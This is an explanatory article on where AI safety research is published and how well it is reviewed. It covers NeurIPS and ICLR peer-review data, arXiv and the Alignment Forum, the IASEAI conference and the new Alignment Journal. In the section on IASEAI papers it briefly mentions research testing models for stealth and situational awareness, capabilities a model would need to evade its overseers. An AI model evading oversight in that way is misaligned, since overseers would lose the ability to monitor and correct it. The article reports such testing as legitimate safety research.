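# Whether AI safety needs its own conferences and journals

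## Where is AI safety research published, and how well is it reviewed there?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One of its main branches, alignment, concerns how to make them pursue the aims people intend. Researchers publish most of this work at general machine learning conferences, on a server for unreviewed papers and on a specialist web forum. Since 2025 the field has also had its own venues, chiefly the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) and the Alignment Journal. Supporters of these venues hold that the older channels are ill-suited to judging safety work, while sceptics fear that separate venues will isolate the field from the machine learning researchers whose help it needs.

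### How publication works

A venue is any place where researchers publish or present work, from a journal to a web forum. Many venues rely on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before the venue decides whether to accept it. Journals run this process in most sciences, but machine learning relies on large annual conferences, especially NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, several reviewers score each one, and the authors reply. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision. The chairs can also reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection.

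A preprint is a paper that its authors make public without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. A workshop is a smaller themed meeting, often held alongside a large conference, with lighter review and usually no formal publication. An archival venue publishes a paper's version of record. The Alignment Journal's planners explain in *An alignment journal features and policies* that authors who publish in an archival venue cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. A safety paper can therefore go from arXiv to a workshop to NeurIPS, but its authors must choose between NeurIPS and an archival safety venue.

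ICLR described the purpose of peer review when it explained its submission rules for 2027. In its view, review picks out the findings that deserve wide attention and pushes authors to improve their work. It also gives outsiders such as policymakers a reason to trust a result, and helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Reviewers judge correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check, and significance, which ICLR calls "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste in problems. Much of the argument over dedicated venues is about which community's taste should apply to safety papers.

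### The main conferences and their workshops

The main track of a big conference is slow. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later, for a conference that opens in December. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Under the 2026 rules, authors choose one of five contribution types, including one for negative results and one for risky ideas with preliminary evidence. NeurIPS warns that the bar for both is high. None of the five types is for safety, so a safety paper competes as theory, as method or as "general". An acceptance here helps a researcher's career more than anything the other existing channels offer.

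Workshops give safety a more visible place. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, up from 63 workshops in 2025. The 2026 list includes "Trustworthy AI Evaluation", "Foundations of Language Model Security" and the third edition of "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond"; in 2025 ICML hosted a workshop on technical AI governance. Organisers run their own calls for papers and can recruit reviewers who know the subject. Workshops are also quicker, with a suggested deadline in 2026 of 29 August for meetings in mid-December. A workshop paper counts for much less on a CV, but most workshops are non-archival, so the same paper can still be submitted to a main track. No safety workshop is certain to return, because organisers must compete each year against three or four rival proposals for each slot, and the conference balances its choice across research areas.

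### arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission is a suitable scholarly paper in the right category, but not whether its results are right. Papers usually appear within days, which gives authors a public date and readers early access. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint during review. Posting a preprint doesn't certify its quality, so its value in a career depends on who reads and cites it.

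In late 2025 arXiv tightened its practice for computer science surveys, which review existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, because it was receiving a flood of them, many AI-generated. Authors must now get such a paper through peer review at a journal or conference before they submit it. The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably refuse papers without proof of acceptance. The rule does not cover papers that report new research. But a good deal of safety writing, especially on governance and on what the risks are, argues a position or surveys a debate, so its authors now need a journal or conference to accept it before they submit it to arXiv, which used to take such papers without peer review.

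### The Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of a community devoted to rational thinking, launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018. The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought that with the internet, a forum could review work faster and more thoroughly and so help the field settle on good standards. The Forum's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, repeats this argument and lists the advantages as immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review.

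In practice, the Forum checks work by limiting who can post directly and through discussion after publication. About 50 to 100 members can post and comment directly. Working professionally on alignment is not enough to become a member; several existing members must be excited by the candidate's work. Anyone else can post on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote the post to the Forum, or submit it to a queue. Queued submissions get a decision within three days, and refusals include at least one sentence of explanation. Either way, the post is public on LessWrong from the start. After publication, readers can object in the comments, authors can revise, and votes feed a karma score, which the Forum keeps separate from LessWrong's.

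Review on the Forum is very fast, and the readers know the subject, but nobody is obliged to read a post. At NeurIPS 2021, by contrast, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors first saw them. A Forum post may draw a long technical argument or no response, depending on who is interested that week. Standing on the Forum can help someone who wants a job at an alignment organisation, but a university hiring committee has little reason to know what a Forum karma score means. Some alignment researchers have also worried that outsiders will be put off by having to reach a research forum through a site about rationality.

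### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper, and the two experiments remain the best direct evidence on the subject. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger repeat as chairs in 2021, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They copied each chosen paper, assigned it two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment.

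| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random baseline assumes that each committee accepts a share *p* of papers by lot. Two committees would then disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. Real committees disagreed on 23%, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin. That figure slightly understates the disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the rate is about 27%. Both committees also reject most submissions, which lowers the overall figure. The fourth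 row matters more to an author, because it shows that a second committee would have rejected half the papers that the first one accepted.

Stricter selection would not help. The two 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and agreed on three. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with three in common.

Much of this disagreement is honest difference of opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline; in 45%, the chair stood by their own committee; and in 7%, the chair conceded that the other had been right. In some cases, however, one committee had caught a faulty proof or a flawed method that the other missed. The result may be skewed, because some authors put more effort into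 answering the reviews of whichever copy had the higher scores.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the 2014 data to find out why reviewers disagreed. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as seen by all reviewers, the reviewer's general tendency to mark generously or harshly, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After they removed the general tendency, the shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and the individual opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, the scores of 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying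 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that the field should give less weight to top conference publications when judging researchers.

### Sixty thousand submissions

The conferences in those experiments were small by today's standards. NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions in 2021. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, accepted 5,290 and needed 20,518 reviewers. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four per reviewer. It accepted 27.4% of all submissions, or 39% of those that reached a decision. ICML 2026 received more than 24,000 papers. The researcher Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 and included another researcher's table in which that year's submissions exceed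 those of all earlier years combined.

Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments and decisions stayed about as consistent, so growth does not have to make them more arbitrary. But neither experiment tested a conference as large as today's, and the 2025 chairs thought that scale was adding noise. They had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and they wrote that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose "expert communities are still emerging". Their example was large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, but the description fits safety research at least as well.

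AI has caused problems with both submissions and reviews. ICLR's 2026 chairs found many submissions that cited nonexistent publications, and they desk-rejected every confirmed case. They also ran two detectors on all the reviews to find any written entirely by a language model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML in which some reviewers were allowed limited use of language models and others were banned from using them. The rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions, perhaps partly because some reviewers broke it. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model anyway.

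### Repairs

Several conferences now try to reduce the number of papers submitted. IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference that met jointly with its European counterpart ECAI in 2026, introduced a fee of 100 US dollars per submission. According to IJCAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)*, the conference waives the fee when none of a paper's authors appears on any other submission, and spends the proceeds on supporting reviewers. It also caps each author at eight papers. ICLR's cap for 2027 is twenty, which its chairs admit is far more than anyone could reasonably write.

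A second ICLR rule affects safety researchers more directly. An author may submit only one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, and people who have never published at a major AI conference do not qualify. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and ICLR accepted those at roughly half the usual rate. The chairs acknowledge that the rule may constrain established researchers from other disciplines. Someone who has published only philosophy articles or Alignment Forum posts would not qualify, and would need a co-author who does to submit a second paper.

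Conferences also have measures aimed at how authors and reviewers behave. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, ICML requires a nominated reviewer for every paper and warns that it may reject all of an author's papers if one is involved in abuse of the system, such as splitting one result into many submissions. The best quarter of reviewers get free registration. NeurIPS withholds reviews from authors who are late with their own, and in 2025 its chairs reversed decisions in eleven cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

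In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) also offered authors private AI feedback on drafts before the ICLR 2027 deadline. When ICML tried the tool, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. NeurIPS now also accepts work already reviewed elsewhere, and will present 88 papers from three machine learning and statistics journals this December (NeurIPS, 2026). Most of these changes are less than a year old, so it is too early to say whether reviews have improved.

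### Safety papers in particular

All of this evidence concerns machine learning papers in general. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not break down their results by subject, and their sample was hardly large enough to do so for safety. If one paper in thirty had been about safety, they would have had only about thirty safety papers. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether safety papers get worse reviews than papers on, say, computer vision, or whether reviewers of safety papers know the field.

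Reviewers can also share a bias, which a consistency experiment cannot detect. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees can agree and both be wrong, and that some variation may protect an unusual type of paper from uniform rejection. If mainstream reviewers tended to find alignment questions speculative or unimportant, both committees would reject the same papers and the experiment would show agreement. To find that bias, a conference would have to send the same safety papers to a committee of general reviewers and a committee of safety specialists, and compare which papers each accepted.

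## What does the IASEAI conference add?

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit based in Paris, runs a conference that is the older of the two main dedicated venues. It also campaigns on policy. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, the association grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Momentum towards international cooperation on AI then stalled, and in May 2024 a steering committee led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell set out to create a civil-society voice on the subject. The association incorporated that November. Russell is its president, and it has more than 2,000 members.

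The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) describes the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", shaping policy, promoting research and building a community. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, recommended a grant of $1.85 million in February 2025, the month of the first conference, and another of $1.95 million in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can spend them on research or lobbying. IASEAI takes no corporate gifts and relies on volunteers, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of a members' session.

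### Two days at the OECD

The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments met in the city just afterwards for the AI Action Summit. Attendance was free but by invitation only. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people applied with a statement of interest or with an abstract for a talk or poster. The organisers therefore chose speakers without seeing full papers, much as a workshop does.

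The conference had over 40 talks, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. ICT4Peace, which took part, lists keynotes from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also spoke. Tracks covered global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the control of real systems.

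Some of the talks were technical. Evi Micha spoke about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of AI answers and developers train the system towards the answers people prefer. Developers usually turn the comparisons into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each answer has a score *s* and people prefer answer *i* to answer *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). If the comparisons are treated as votes, as Micha treated them, the model breaks basic principles that a fair method of combining preferences should satisfy. Micha proposed other rules that satisfy them. The topic would suit NeurIPS just as well, unlike that of a panel at the same meeting on who decides when AI is "safe enough".

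IASEAI closed the conference with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. It urged them to recognize how significant recent developments in AI are and to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society. It also called for more publicly funded research, global cooperation and binding safety standards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the statement came from the research and deliberations at the conference. But IASEAI issued it on the second day of a two-day meeting, so much of it was presumably drafted before the talks.

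### From talks to papers

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to a Forbes article excerpted in Fathom's *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

The workshops kept the light submission route of 2025. The AIMII Workshop, on AI, manipulation and the integrity of information, had its own call for posters and short talks, with submissions due by 10 January and decisions by 17 January. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes another workshop, in which researchers from this German AI institute worked with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford on human oversight under the EU's AI Act. DFKI researchers also presented GRACE, a design that splits an AI agent's choices into two steps. One module applies logical rules, learned from a human instructor's feedback,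 to work out which actions are permissible. A second picks the most effective of those, and a third monitors compliance.

The IASEAI conference first produced a volume of peer-reviewed papers in 2026. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference came out on 15 July, four and a half months after the meeting, and contains 58 items. NeurIPS accepted about ninety times as many papers for its main track in 2025. IASEAI does not seem to have published how many submissions it received, so outsiders cannot tell how selective it was. The publisher is AAAI Press, the imprint of a long-established AI society. Its staff check the formatting, metadata and presentation of accepted papers but do not review the science again, so the publisher's name is little evidence of how well IASEAI's reviewers did their work.

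Publishing a paper at IASEAI can prevent its authors from publishing it at NeurIPS later, because the IASEAI proceedings are archival in practice. Authors sign a copyright agreement, and each paper gets a DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries and search engines use. Authors can still post preprints, and AAAI Press suggests putting an extended version on arXiv. It asks only that they later add a link to the published version.

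The publisher recommends this because papers are limited to ten pages of content and the proceedings exclude supplementary material. Authors have to post long proofs elsewhere, so the version of record can lack the part that a technical reader most needs to check.

Both conferences took place in Paris in February, and a third on the same rhythm would fall in early 2027.

### What kind of papers?

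The proceedings are ordered alphabetically by first author, so any long stretch is a fair sample. Judging by their titles, about eleven of the 25 papers from Li to Scher present or test a technical system, and about ten deal with law, policy or the conduct of companies and governments. Mary Phuong and colleagues test advanced models for stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to evade its overseers. In the next paper, Amanda Potasznik compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

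The mainstream ML conferences would have little use for the last two, but such papers could already go to AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AAAI Press, 2026) lists programme chairs from law, the social sciences and philosophy as well as computer science. IASEAI adds a volume in which policy work appears beside tests of frontier models. It may also help people who write position papers, since an IASEAI acceptance ought to satisfy arXiv's new rule.

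The same breadth makes reviewing harder. The sample also includes a mathematical result on reinforcement learning, an analysis of legal protection under the AI Act and a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients. Hardly anyone is competent to judge all of these, and a programme committee that covers so many fields may have only one or two people who can check a given proof. But a conference with 58 items can look for suitable reviewers by hand, which NeurIPS is too large to do. It is not clear from the proceedings whether IASEAI did so in 2026.

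### Safety and ethics researchers

AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and present harms, has developed largely apart from AI safety. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears at machine learning and language-processing conferences, while research on fairness and accountability appears mainly at ethics conferences.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation between the two fields by classifying 6,442 papers by keywords and mapping their co-authorships. The papers came from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one researcher from each field, compared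 with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

The gap is real, but it is narrower than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of authors in that network had keywords of both kinds somewhere in their work. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with very many others, and would exist even if the fields were not divided.

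Roytburg and Miller think IASEAI was designed to fill this gap, and the attendance in 2025 supports them. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, written by an attending analyst, describes warnings about uncontrollable AI and a lively dispute over whether anyone can remove bias from AI systems within the same two days. One speaker, Derek Leben, drew on the philosopher John Rawls to combine several measures of fairness and rank them by priority. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a keynote and now sits on IASEAI's Council.

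But Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's own call for papers tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, events that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and mixed panels to review those papers. Mixed panels would make it easier to publish work that spans safety and ethics. They would also worsen the problem of technical depth, since each legal scholar on the panel for a machine learning paper takes a place that could have gone to someone able to check the mathematics. One way to avoid this is to add the outside reviewer to a full set of specialists, though that means more reviewing.

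### Access to officials, and who is missing

IASEAI has twice met in the building of an intergovernmental organisation, which machine learning conferences seldom do, and its leaders use the conference for diplomacy. In February 2026, Russell joined a panel with ministers in New Delhi and presented the coming Paris meeting as a place to work on governance across borders. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the panel.

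IASEAI's access to governments has not yet brought it visible influence. Within days of the 2025 call to action, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the AI Action Summit's pledges, and Vice-President JD Vance warned there against overregulation. A year later the United States sent no meaningful delegation to IASEAI's conference, according to *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, The Gentle Light's summary of a news report. A new association could not reasonably be expected to change American policy in a year. But the United States has most of the leading AI companies, and its government has shown little interest, which matters to researchers who choose IASEAI in order to reach governments.

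The Center for AI Policy, an American group that favours regulation, sent someone to the first conference. In *IASEAI '25* (2025), it observed that the meeting had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety, and argued that the debate must include those who doubt the need for regulation. Forrester's analyst noted that the companies that buy and use AI were also absent. In the analyst's view, these companies have leverage over AI developers because they can demand safe products.

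An obvious cause in 2025 was that people could attend only if the organisers invited them. In 2026, peer-reviewed submission let people take part without being known to the organisers, and the conference reached people from 65 countries, which is a lot for a second edition. Distance and paperwork are still obstacles. Contributors to the AIMII workshop had less than six weeks between acceptance and the event, which is short notice for anyone who needs a visa and a travel grant.

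### Campaigning and refereeing

IASEAI continued its policy work after the call to action. According to Stellar Moments, its priorities for 2026 include a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, limits on lethal autonomous weapons, and a requirement that developers prove before release that their systems will not cross certain "red lines". The association was also considering a principle on weapons that would bind its members, modelled on the American Medical Association's ban on doctors taking part in executions. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the 2026 conference also stressed the need for international red lines. One speaker at the first conference went further and urged people to work together to prevent artificial general intelligence altogether, according to *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides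 by the New Zealand researcher Ali Knott.

If someone submits a paper arguing that red lines of this kind are unworkable, the body that judges it has publicly committed itself to the opposite view. The problem extends to technical work, because the mission refers to AI systems that are "guaranteed" to be safe, and CDAC Network describes the research aim as "provably safe" AI. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prove a large neural network safe, and rely on tests and monitoring instead. Even honest reviewers may find a familiar conclusion easier to believe, and authors who expect reviewers to be unsympathetic may send their papers elsewhere.

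It is common for one organisation to both lobby and publish research, as the American Medical Association does with *JAMA*, one of medicine's leading journals. Such arrangements depend on editors who can accept papers that embarrass the owner. There is some evidence that IASEAI's reviewers can do this, since they accepted Roytburg and Miller's paper, which criticises the conference's own tracks, and the tests by Phuong and colleagues, which involve no guarantees. But these are mild cases. None of the 25 titles from Li to Scher indicates an argument against regulating AI, and without submission figures, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rejected such papers or never received any.

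Publishing at IASEAI carries a reputational risk for authors. According to ICLR, one reason for peer review is that it gives policymakers grounds to trust a result. Officials who already favour strict rules will probably accept an IASEAI paper on those grounds, but officials who oppose such rules can say that the paper comes from a campaign, even if its reviewers were scrupulous. This matters most for papers on law and policy, which have the fewest other venues. IASEAI could weaken that objection by guaranteeing in writing that its programme chairs are independent of the Council and by publishing how many papers are submitted and accepted in each track.

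## Would a dedicated journal review alignment research better?

While IASEAI covers many fields, the Alignment Journal covers a small part of one and pays specialists to read each submission closely. Its founders think that careful review of alignment work is scarce because nobody rewards it. Alignment researchers were arguing about whether to have a journal well before this one opened.

### An earlier proposal and its critics

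A proposal on the Alignment Forum was motivated by complaints that theoretical alignment work got little detailed feedback from experts and that the papers were scattered across many places. The proposer gave "Logical Induction", a paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, as one example of work that conferences were unlikely to take.

One critic replied that a journal for artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and had published some safety papers. The critic had heard safety researchers say that a paper in it was probably not worth reading, and that people sent work there when no "real conference" would take it. The proposer had not known about the AGI journal and conceded the point, then suggested a smaller scheme in which forum members would earn a token by reviewing someone's post and exchange it for a review of their own post. The critic thought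 that was worth trying.

Others doubted that peer review produces useful feedback at all. A commenter with several physics papers said the only helpful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation, but allowed that physics might do peer review badly. Another saw peer review as mainly quality control, and thought the comments that advance a field are suggestions to combine one idea with another, which people make in conversation.

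The proposer answered that alignment papers did get good feedback, but mostly in private documents that authors shared with people they knew. Readers could not see this feedback, and newcomers without contacts could not get it. This is a good argument that a journal would improve access to feedback, but the proposer accepted that its reviews would be only about as good as the private comments, or a little worse.

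A sceptic on the Forum also objected that a new journal would divide attention, and wanted all relevant work linked from LessWrong and the Forum so that researchers would not have to follow another site. The Alignment Journal partly meets this objection, because its founders plan to announce submissions on the Forum and to publish under an open licence that lets anyone repost a paper.

### Two trials at ILIAD

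The present journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematical and conceptual side of alignment. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) describes the first attempt to publish papers from the series. About 120 people attended the 2024 conference in Berkeley, and the proceedings came out more than eight months later with nine workshop papers. The organisers asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of submissions but called the delay "silly".

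The second conference, in August 2025, was called ODYSSEY. According to *Announcing ILIAD2*, participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The organisers offered reviewers for the proceedings $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's content, strengths and weaknesses. With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the abstract, reviewing a paper cost about $850.

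ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly, but after the conference they were slow to answer authors' replies. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but saw very little of this. When they reported this, the organisers had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers. They also had no unpaid group for comparison, and admitted that they could not separate the effect of payment from that of the conference deadline. ODYSSEY showed that the procedure was workable, but not that payment makes reviews faster or better.

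The abstracts are easier to judge, because anyone can read them. In an abstract for a decision theory paper that tries to define a "fair" decision problem, Daniel Herrmann told readers that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, that the proofs may seem anticlimactic and that the main contribution is conceptual. In an abstract for a paper on how general abilities emerge as AI models grow, Rif Saurous pointed out that the paper's mathematical model only calculates how a system of fixed capacity would best divide that capacity between tasks, and that nothing in the model learns. A reader learns much more from either abstract than from the fact that a conference accepted the paper.

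### From preprint to publication

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the Alignment Journal's managing editors. In its first announcement, the journal prioritized work that needs closer assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. The founders think conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers, while older journals are slow and seldom have editors or reviewers who know the alignment literature. The NeurIPS experiments show that conference decisions are unreliable, but they don't show that conferences undervalue alignment theory.

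The founders chose a journal over another conference because they wanted to publish all year without the work of running an event. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whom conferences tend to miss when they recruit reviewers from their own authors. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) moved to year-round submission after finding that reviewing all papers at once meant assigning them to whoever was available. Without a conference deadline, authors and reviewers have less reason to hurry, so the founders hope to motivate them with early-review bonuses and periodic awards.

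Authors must first post a preprint under their own names, on arXiv or one of four similar servers, which lets reviewers see who wrote a paper. NeurIPS tries to hide this. In a field this small, some reviewers will be judging work by a friend or a possible employer. The journal makes exceptions to the preprint rule for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, which should help some authors affected by arXiv's new rule on surveys and position papers.

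A senior editor screens each submission and can desk-reject it. If it passes, the senior editor usually recruits an action editor, whose role is like an area chair's. The paper then appears on the journal's home page, where researchers can nominate themselves to review it. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but the editors will typically invite at most one of them. The founders have also had promising results using language models to find potential reviewers. Self-nomination should bring in people who want to read the paper, although some of them will be the author's allies or rivals. The public list can also embarrass authors, because when a paper disappears from it, everyone can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

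Under the plan of April 2026, reviewers stay anonymous and their discussion with the authors stays private until a decision. If the paper is accepted, the journal names the reviewers by default. The founders hope that reviewers will criticize more frankly in private and take more care because they may later be credited. If a paper is rejected, its authors never learn who reviewed it, and the founders concede that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without being identified.

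Each accepted paper comes with what the journal now calls a review summary, a text like the ODYSSEY abstracts. One reviewer writes it, drawing on the whole discussion. Authors do not have to agree with it, but if they cannot get it changed, they can still withdraw the paper. The editor will then look for wording that both sides can accept. Authors may use this power to soften criticism, so the first published summaries will be worth comparing with ODYSSEY's. Rejected papers get no summary, so readers gain nothing from the work of reviewing them.

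The journal is archival but will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper. New theoretical results might count as a substantial extension, but proofs cut from the original for space would not. A researcher who publishes a theorem at NeurIPS can therefore also publish a deeper treatment of it in the journal.

### Language models

Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The founders are also considering giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at $30 to $50 per paper. They would probably share it only after the reviewers had posted their own reports, so that the reviewers don't all start from the same AI assessment.

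Seth Lazar, a philosopher on the senior editorial board, also edits *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a new series with a stricter rule that bars papers written by AI. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes Lazar's concern that AI systems can now produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in a single attempt. The two policies do not directly conflict, since a person can write a paper with some help from a model. But a journal that accepts conceptual arguments also faces many superficially plausible submissions, and a bad argument is harder to spot than a bad proof that a computer can check. Riedel expects the editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first and does not know how soon they will need automated filters.

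### What a review pays

The April plan included a trial pay schedule. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 for each page of the paper, not counting appendices, and the journal would double that sum for an excellent review. It would add $100 for every week by which the review beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for the summary. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
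|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | none | $500 |
| Early bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The founders thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper, three and a half times the cost at ODYSSEY. They compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce, including salaries. A small journal with donors can afford $3,000 per paper, but at that rate ICLR would have paid about $59 million for its 2026 submissions.

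The pay schedule at launch may differ from the April rates. The Alignment Journal promises payment "with a bonus for being early" on its home page but gives no amounts there.

Paying reviewers by quality requires someone to judge quality, which the founders expect to cause trouble. Reviewers may resent an editor's verdict or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may reward their friends. Academics outside the field may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The founders' main remedy is to treat payment as an experiment and change or drop it if it has bad effects. Advisory board members can also act as ombudsmen and hear complaints against editors. These measures address disputes after they arise. A flat fee for any competent review would be a simpler protection against favouritism, but it would not reward excellent reviews.

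Some of the best-qualified reviewers cannot accept payment, including foreign graduate students on education visas and most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The journal plans to let reviewers send their fee to a charity instead, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. It can learn from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research and also pays its evaluators. David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, is a co-author of *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026).

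### What the journal will not take

The acceptance criteria are correctness, insight and value. A paper has to advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the best thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. Papers don't have to be strictly novel, so a synthesis of existing work can qualify. The editors also want negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published claims.

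The scope is much narrower than the journal's name suggests. A submission's main claim must still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem passes this test, and so does a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors will normally desk-reject new benchmarks, datasets and tests of what models can do or tend to do, unless the paper also offers a theoretical or conceptual advance. The same goes for interpretability papers that report findings from inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now, the journal is unlikely to review work on governance, ethics, human–AI interaction or security engineering.

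This excludes a large share of current safety research. The tests of stealth and situational awareness that Phuong and colleagues published at IASEAI would need a theoretical contribution to get past the editors, and the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would be out of scope. The editors do welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so they will have to decide case by case how much theory such a study needs.

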